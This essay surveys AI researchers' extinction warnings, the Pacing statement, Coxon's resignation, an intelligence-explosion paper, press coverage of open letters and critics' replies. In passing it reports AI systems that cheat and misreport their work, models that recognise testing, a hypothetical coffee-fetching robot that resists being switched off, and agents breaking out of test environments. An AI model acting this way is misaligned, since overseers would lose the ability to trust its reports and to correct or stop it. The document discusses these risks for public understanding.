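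Soares liked the text's passage about automated research and its plain request for help. He objected to the opening. Experts disagree about whether AI has a modest or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilization, he argued, and engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would not start by praising the shorter commute. He also thought security measures would be useless against a superintelligence that was improving itself. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Zvi also preferred that wording, but thought far fewer people would have signed if the text had included the word "stop".

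The senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and five Anthropic co-founders (Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah). Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Zvi found only one American developer conspicuously absent, Elon Musk's xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

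Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quoted, compared the number of signatories from each company with its number of employees on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the totals cover all staff and some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the need for such tools. Neither endorsement committed the company to any immediate change.

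The Pacing statement is unusual for an employee letter because its signatories addressed a government, with their employers' approval. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on the signatories' own management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded that the board bring Altman back. Their employers' approval helped the Pacing signatories assemble a remarkable list of names, but it also means that most of them probably risked little by signing.

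### An option instead of a slowdown

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The comments that 70 signatories left on the statement's website, which akrolsmir copied, show a wider range of views.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather see a planned attempt than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he was wary of both regulatory capture and governments with powerful technology. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

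These people could sign the same request because preparing to slow down sacrifices much less than slowing down. Suppose that a slowdown would forfeit 50 units of benefits, that it would prevent 300 units of harm if AI progress turned out to be dangerous, and that the tools would take 1 unit to develop. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent would oppose an immediate slowdown, because the expected 30 units of prevented harm are less than the 50 units of lost benefits. The same person would support developing the tools. If they work, and people use them only when necessary, the expected gain is 10 percent of 250 units (300 minus 50), or 25, minus the 1 unit spent on development.

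Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent would also fund the tools, but might not want to wait. To this person, an immediate slowdown is worth 100 units, while waiting is worth 124 if the tools always work and everyone recognizes the danger in time, but only 61.5 if that happens half the time. So people with different levels of worry can agree on preparation but disagree about the next step. Much of their disagreement is about whether the danger will be visible before it is too late, which the statement does not address.

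The calculation also leaves out any damage the tools themselves might do. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. But he signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would certainly be bad.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge, which was also the Center for AI Safety's aim in 2023. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

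### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after the Pacing statement, one of its signatories, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he considered the safety work inadequate under so much pressure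 but never called it fake.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI shares, which could only lose value if his warning frightened investors. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would. He did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing, and his posts instead report what colleagues believe and predict how competitive pressure will affect them.

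"Could kill us all" also describes a possibility without giving its probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He later said that current models posed little risk and that he was worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

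Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts by other current and former staff. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less sure and had no probability estimate for literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

Coxon's colleagues confirmed that some people at the labs hold the belief he described. Their replies cannot show how many do, because employees who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to post.

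Earlier resignations had received far less attention. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Fortune doubted that Coxon's argument explained the difference.

### Paul Christiano and the Palisade interviews

In the same week, Paul Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, so his warning was more surprising than one from a lifelong pessimist.

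Christiano estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the risk to rise to about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. They are not estimates of extinction, though he thought most people could die afterward. He presented them as a rough indication of the size of the problem and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable numbers. He was just as unsure about when AI would fully automate AI research, which he thought might take several months or several years.

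When asked that month, he also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement years earlier, but he disputed critics' reading of it. He said he owned no OpenAI shares.

The non-profit Palisade Research then published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 it had recorded. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put the chance at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

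| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next decade |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% and 15% | One year and three years |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | About 50% | None reported |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" | None reported |

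Averaging these numbers would be misleading because they cover different events and periods, and none of the people who gave them published a calculation. Palisade acknowledged that its sample was unrepresentative because it found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety team members were overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon.

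An AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gives a better idea of opinion in the wider field. The 1,489 researchers who answered the question about the probability of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, a weakness shared with the 2023 survey. Even so, the results suggest that Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are ordinary for AI researchers and that Irving's is high.

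### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Most of these warnings depend on the premise of the Pacing statement, that automated research could make AI progress explode. Later in September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined that premise in detail. Its 22 authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with Hinton, Bengio and other academics.

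They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while new chips take years. AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. The systems still cheat, misreport their work and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028.

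Whether this leads to an explosion depends largely on the returns to research effort, *r*, usually defined as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. After full automation, AI systems are the researchers, so more efficient software means a larger workforce. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce is 2 to the power of *r* times as large, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2 to the power of 1 − *r*.

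If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the previous one, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 15 percent longer, and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

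Other obstacles might well prevent or slow an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The paper leaves open whether they do. Training runs can take three months or more, and the paper reports no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress. There are also no data on which research tasks will resist automation.

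The paper cautiously concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, but gives no probability for it. Its account of the dangers mentions extinction once, as the extreme case of losing control, and spends as much space on other harms, such as a state or company gaining unchecked power. It also says that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

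Their first request is more concrete than the one in the Pacing statement. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how people oversee those systems. These reports would also reduce the main weakness of insiders' warnings, because outsiders could check some of the claims they now have to take on trust.

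### Why they keep building it

Coxon quit, but most of the people who agreed with him stayed in their jobs. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than his resignation. Zeteo asked Hubinger whether making a plan for alignment wasn't his own job. When Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, Zeteo wondered whether he would still say so after the company went public.

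Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* gives three reasons why AI laboratories continue their work: the benefits may outweigh the risk, researchers can't make dangerous systems safe without building them, and a competitor will build them anyway.

The first reason is weak coming from anyone who accepts a figure like Hubinger's. People may risk their own lives for a large reward, but this gamble also risks the lives of billions who have not agreed to it. The second reason is better, since Coxon himself said that models now recognize when someone is testing them, a problem researchers could only speculate about before such models existed. But this justifies studying each new system thoroughly and does not explain the hurry to build the next one.

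The third reason is the most important, and Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement needs enforcement. Many of the signatories describe a milder problem, saying they would slow down if they could be sure that everyone else would. In that case, reliable verification might be enough. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and could stop on their own. OpenAI did pause some training by itself that summer, which shows that a temporary halt is possible, though a long one would cost far more.

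Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Palisade also interviewed, left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Nanda's reason for staying holds for people who study safety, provided their work does not mainly help their employer build AI faster, but it is harder to apply to people who make the models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, signed the Pacing statement and wrote only that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous" and that the ability to slow down seemed prudent.

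Employees who warn about AI while working for companies that build it may still be right, but their sincerity is harder for outsiders to judge. When Palisade's interviewers raised the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

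## How the press reported the statements

Most people probably learned of these statements from the headline and first lines of a news story. A journalist had already chosen which signatories to name and how to shorten the request.

### The pause letter

The pause letter leaked before the agreed publication time but still got wide coverage. A forum post, *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, lists coverage by the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, NBC, ABC, CNN, CBS and Time. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk discussed the letter on three BBC programmes, according to the centre's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

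A press release from Montreal, which PR Newswire (2023) distributed on 29 March, opened with Yoshua Bengio, who works there. News organizations gave Elon Musk more prominence. Reuters (2023) headlined its story *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. In CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, Kelly (2023) described the institute as a nonprofit "backed by Musk". Two days later, Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters corrected that story, which had called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor rather than a major one.

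These first reports described the danger much as the letter did. "Risks to society" and "out of control" are the letter's own phrases, and none of the headlines mentioned extinction. Some journalists described the request less accurately. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), in Fortune, reported a call for a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." The word "ban" made a voluntary halt sound compulsory, and the description omitted the letter's words "at least". A fuller Reuters report, *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023), included the shared safety protocols and independent audits.

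The letter's reputation as a warning of doom seems to have grown afterwards. On 29 March Time also published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth, and readers who saw both texts that week could easily have confused his argument with the letter's. By 31 March Reuters was reporting complaints that the institute cared more about imagined apocalypses than about present harms.

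Two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) described the extinction statement as experts coming together "again" to worry that AI could harm or even end human life. Roose summarized the March letter in one sentence, quoting its passage about an out-of-control race but leaving out propaganda and jobs. Will Knight of Wired, quoted by MIT News, noticed that this public reception poorly matched what signatories had told the MIT students.

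The institute is partly responsible for this, because readers are more likely to remember the letter's question about nonhuman minds replacing humanity than its request for watermarks.

### Chief executives and the extinction statement

The New York Times had the extinction statement before its release. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* preserves an early version of Roose's story, which described the signatories as "planning to warn on Tuesday". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the release coincided with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials expected to discuss AI regulation.

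The Center for AI Safety's press release attributed the statement to "Top AI Scientists" and named Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio first. Newspapers and broadcasters mostly attributed it to company leaders. Roose's headline said "Industry Leaders", and he named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei before the two scientists. Al Jazeera's headline was *AI poses 'risk of extinction', tech CEOs warn* (Hale, 2023), and The Washington Post's was *AI poses risk of extinction on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. DW's headline credited executives, although its article correctly reported that Hinton and Bengio topped the list and that academics and businesspeople made up most of the rest.

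Reporters had good reason to focus on the executives. Scientists had warned about AI before, but it was strange for the heads of three companies to warn that their own product might end human life, as Roose pointed out. Altman had also testified before the Senate two weeks earlier.

Crediting the statement to chief executives made it easier to dismiss, because readers will wonder whether they have a commercial motive. Readers have less reason to wonder this about Hinton, who had just left Google. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* made a joke of the industry warning about its own work, even though the article named Hinton and Bengio as the top two signatories. Critics almost immediately called the statement marketing, for example in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The next day, Salon's *Is AI really a threat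 on par with nuclear war?* (2023) gave much of its space to critics, including the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, who called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people".

The statement was only 22 words long, so journalists could quote it in full, which protected it from the worst distortions, but they still added to it. CNN (2023) described the signatories as "pleading for policymakers to erect some guardrails", though they had not asked lawmakers for anything. The phrase "on par with nukes" compared the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, whereas the statement had compared their priority. The center's own headline had made the same change. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned bias, misinformation and cyberattacks that day. CNN quoted him, and the Los Angeles Times noted that the center divides AI risks into eight categories, but none of this appeared in the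 headlines.

The Center for AI Safety was pleased with the coverage. Its *AISN #28* (2023) lists eleven major outlets and a place on the front page of the New York Times. CNN complained in its media newsletter that news organizations had treated a warning of human extinction as "just another headline" and that some large ones, which it did not name or count, had left it off their homepages. Both accounts can be true, since an outlet can publish one story about a warning and then move on.

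The Columbia Journalism Review considered how reporters should cover warnings of extinction from AI when experts disagree about the risk. Its writer Mike Laws thought the disagreement itself made AI an existential question and that journalists "may have to get used to covering it on such terms".

### Prince Harry and the Superintelligence Statement

Bloomberg published its story on the Superintelligence Statement at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 22 October 2025. The institute had probably set an embargo until midnight, and this time it seems to have held.

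The Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and mentioned computer scientists next. Fortune ran the AP story under a headline that included a call for a ban "before it destroys the world". Bloomberg paired Harry with Hinton. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, but no scientists. GB News' *Prince Harry warns 'no second chance' in new open letter* was a story about the royal family, based on the personal note Harry had added to his signature.

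"Ban" was a fair summary of "prohibition", and the institute itself used the word in the title of its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The conditions were reported less fully. Bloomberg's opening paragraphs included the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public buy-in. Semafor mentioned neither and described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which sounds broader than the statement's text.

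Celebrities helped the statement reach people who do not follow news about AI. They are a less likely reason for the coverage in the largest outlets, since CNN, the BBC and the Washington Post had all covered the 2023 texts, which had no royal signatory. The number of signatures rose from more than 800 at launch to over 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the time of the institute's newsletter. Nobody can tell how many people signed because of Prince Harry, since the institute had also opened the statement to the public.

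The Future of Life Institute considered the mix of signatories a strength. It asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter, and saw this as evidence that AI was bringing left and right together. Its newsletter still listed Nobel laureates and AI scientists first and artists fourth. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that the signatories included the two most cited scientists of all time.

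The argument against including celebrities is that they know no more about superintelligence than the reader does. When a report leads with them, Hinton and Bengio's judgement looks like one more famous person's opinion, and someone who read only Semafor would not learn that any expert had signed. The singer Grimes signed the extinction statement too, but it had avoided this problem because the center listed scientists first and reporters were interested in the executives.

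How much this matters depends on which part of the Superintelligence Statement the signatures are meant to support. Prince Harry's signature is no evidence about whether superintelligence could be controlled. But the statement also demands public consent, and on that question a broadcaster like Glenn Beck, whose audience may distrust scientists, has as much standing as a professor. The celebrity signatures brought the Future of Life Institute publicity for its demand for consent but somewhat weakened its case about control.

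### The Pacing statement as a call for a slowdown

Bloomberg was the first to report that the Pacing statement was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The employees had asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible later.

CNN published Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) on the same day. Her first sentence said the employees were urging the government to slow AI development "so that safety and security measures can catch up", and her second described their actual request. The first description spread more widely. A day later, MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) summarized the statement in almost the same words as Gold's first sentence.

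Other publications made the same change. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported that researchers had "begged" the government to slow AI down. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reported a request to help slow the release of advanced models, but the employees were worried about automated research, which can speed up inside a company even if it releases nothing. OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) has the error only in its title. Its summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, correctly describes support for mechanisms to control the pace.

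Some outlets described the request accurately in a few words. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the employees wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder reported that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and The Next Web cited NBC News for the same point. Axios at first described a framework "capable of throttling" development, but a week later it headlined a story for Seattle readers *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026).

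Journalists had some excuse for reading "pace" as "slow". It is an odd verb, which the organizers chose partly because it is softer than "pause", and most people are likely to read it that way. Altman, who had not signed, said in a podcast on the day of the release that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Gold took this to mean that it might be time to slow down. Some signatories, such as Leo Gao, did want a slowdown.

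The Next Web quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote of the AI companies, "They could just stop." This is a strong reply to people who want to slow down today, but a weaker one to people who want to be able to slow down together later. Zvi complained that many opponents began by ignoring this distinction.

Journalists had made a similar mistake two years earlier with the Right to Warn letter, which asked for whistleblower protections. Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* described it as the latest letter "seeking to slow the runaway train of AI development".

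In September 2026, many people treated Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction as a public relations blunder or as calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch. They overlooked that such estimates had been public for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reminded readers that Hinton had given 10 to 20 percent and Musk up to 20 percent.

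### Counting the coverage

This account is based on individual news stories. Nobody appears to have published a study that counts news reports about extinction in the days before and after any of the statements. The closest available research covers longer periods and broader subjects.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the harms that news articles attributed to AI between January 2022 and October 2024. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) and *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) compare coverage before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

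| Study | Sample | Coding method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries | The language model GPT-4o extracted 47,731 negative impacts, which the researchers grouped into six kinds | Existential risks were 6.7 percent of the total in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 5,846 articles from the year centred on ChatGPT's release | Software matched words to types of situation, such as a warning | Situations involving danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent |
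| *Setting the AI Agenda* | Opinion articles in Swedish newspapers | Researchers classified each article's core argument as short-term risk, long-term risk or neither | From January 2023, short-term risk grew most and long-term risk only modestly; most articles argued neither |

These results suggest that extinction did not dominate news about AI. In the worldwide sample, existential risks ranked fifth of the six kinds, ahead of environmental risks and well behind harms to society. A related study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that socioeconomic and environmental risks dominated. Yet Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the worldwide count, has complained of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A few dramatic stories can shape what people remember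 even if they make up a small part of newspaper coverage.

The worldwide sample has two weaknesses. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. And an average over almost three years would hide a brief surge. If existential risks made up 30 percent of the harms in each of two weeks in 2023 and 6 percent in each of the other 146 weeks, and every week had the same amount of coverage, the overall figure would be only 6.3 percent.

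*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers a period closer to the dates of the statements. The second half of that period runs from December 2022 to the end of May 2023, which includes the pause letter and at most the first day or so of the extinction statement. The paper's measure of danger rose by about a quarter in relative terms, and warnings grew especially fast. A headline like "experts warn" is a warning in this sense, so the pause letter may have contributed. But ChatGPT itself gave people plenty to warn about in those months, and its effect cannot be separated from the letter's using these figures.

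A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a newspaper database contained more than 2,000 English-language items on AI and existential risk published since 2005. The number rose clearly from around 2017, so press coverage was already growing years before the pause letter. The count does not distinguish stories that took the danger seriously from stories that mocked it.

Even less research covers whom journalists quoted. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics, used close reading to try to identify who promotes the extinction story in British news and whose voices are missing, but that method cannot measure how common each voice is. The large counts also predate the Superintelligence Statement, so there are no comparable figures on how often reporters led with Prince Harry or used the word "slowdown".

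## The objection that extinction is speculative and distracts from present harms

Critics of the statements often claim both that the evidence for extinction risk is weak and that talking about it takes attention away from harm AI is already doing. Either claim could be true without the other, because the first depends on what future AI systems could do and the second on how people, funders and governments react to warnings now. For example, a well-founded warning might still draw attention away from other problems.

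### Forecasts without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction. Forecasters normally start from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid paths. There are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity and no theory that predicts one, so forecasters have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but they point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to other speculative threats, such as alien invasion.

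Forecasts of the risk disagree. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Some of the gap exists because the two figures cover different events and periods. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", but that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. It is hard to believe both, because someone who is clueless about a risk has no reason to prefer the lower number.

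Waiting will not settle the matter either. Nobody could compare forecasts after an extinction, and survival may be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1 percent. Survival to 2036 would have a 90 percent chance under the first forecast and a 99.9 percent chance under the second, so it would favour the second by only 1.11 to 1.

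Some signatories concede much of this objection. Sam Altman said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In a separate article, Axios explained that a 10 percent risk figure can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not show that the danger is small, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high. Their point about aliens is harder to answer, since governments cannot act on every disaster someone can imagine. The best reply is that companies are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence and researchers can study its predecessors, neither of which is true of an alien invasion.

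### Testing the individual steps

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the tech industry's power, objects more generally that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

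In 2025, Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible causes of extinction. They could not rule out any of the three, but thought anyone trying to kill everybody would face significant obstacles. Vermeer has written elsewhere that, to cause extinction, an AI system would need to adopt it as a goal and gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about. The system would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and then keep running without them.

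These four conditions are not independent, because a system that could hide a plan from its operators would probably also be good at persuading people. The chance of all four could therefore be much higher than the one in ten thousand that comes from giving each a 10 percent chance and multiplying. The first condition may also be too strict, because a system could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal, as people have driven many animal species extinct by clearing land.

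Khlaaf is right that nobody can test the whole prediction in advance, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model takes harmful actions that nobody requested, resists being switched off or helps a novice make a pathogen. Scientists study nuclear winter this way, by measuring how smoke behaves and modelling the rest.

The step from software to a lethal disease is particularly uncertain. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. He said that the sequence, temperature and order all matter, that one mistake ruins the result, and that drug design would be very easy if such things usually worked.

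The psychologist Steven Pinker also doubts that greater intelligence overcomes such obstacles. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last in an ordinary sense, and that one will eventually exceed humans. This is a good answer to the complaint that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but a weaker one to Xing, because even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

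### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as an important technology, but a "normal" one, like electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because companies need to turn new methods into products and other organizations then need to change how they work. They think people will remain in control, and that much human work will consist of controlling AI. They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

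Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but it offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. Neither does an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that society should invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences, because preventing the spread of dangerous AI depends on a single chokepoint and fails once someone gets past it.

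They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The ban in the Superintelligence Statement has the first feature. It also has the second if the danger is that a terrorist misuses a model, because the ban would penalize a company for someone else's crime, but not if the danger is that the company loses control of its own system, because the company would then be responsible.

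Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent prompted questions about extinction in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor published another essay that month, but according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they did not respond directly to the estimate. They argued that alignment cannot guarantee safety by itself. They would add three more layers:

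- control, through isolated test environments, human oversight and live monitoring
- defensive AI that organizations use to stop attacks by other AI
- plans for restoring essential services after an attack succeeds

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic ammette* reports that they criticized both the pessimism of some AI safety researchers and the cybersecurity specialists who see nothing new in the danger. This puts them closer to many signatories than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. Their main remaining disagreement with the signatories is about timing. Narayanan told Persuasion that policymakers should take AI seriously, but he distinguished his view from claims that it will transform the world within a year or two. Layers of defence are a sensible plan if governments have decades to build them, but they are much less reassuring if Nate Soares is right that security measures would be useless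 against a superintelligence that kept improving itself.

### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

On the day of the extinction statement, Yann LeCun argued that superhuman AI could not be near the top of a list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make it safe before researchers had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog, and later compared such discussion to regulating transatlantic jets in 1925. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to social animals like humans, and that engineers could build safety limits into AI systems' objectives.

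Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but nobody could investigate a disaster that killed everyone. That is why Benjamin Rosman, the roboticist who signed the pause letter, worried about having only one chance to get something right. On domination, Stuart Russell replies that a machine can be dangerous without wanting to dominate. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Yoshua Bengio likewise warned in May 2026 of machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

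LeCun's claim that the discussion is premature has become harder to defend since 2023, because AI systems can now finish research tasks that take experts hours or days. He does see dangers in AI. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that the biggest is "capture and centralized control of AI," because people will get all their information through AI.

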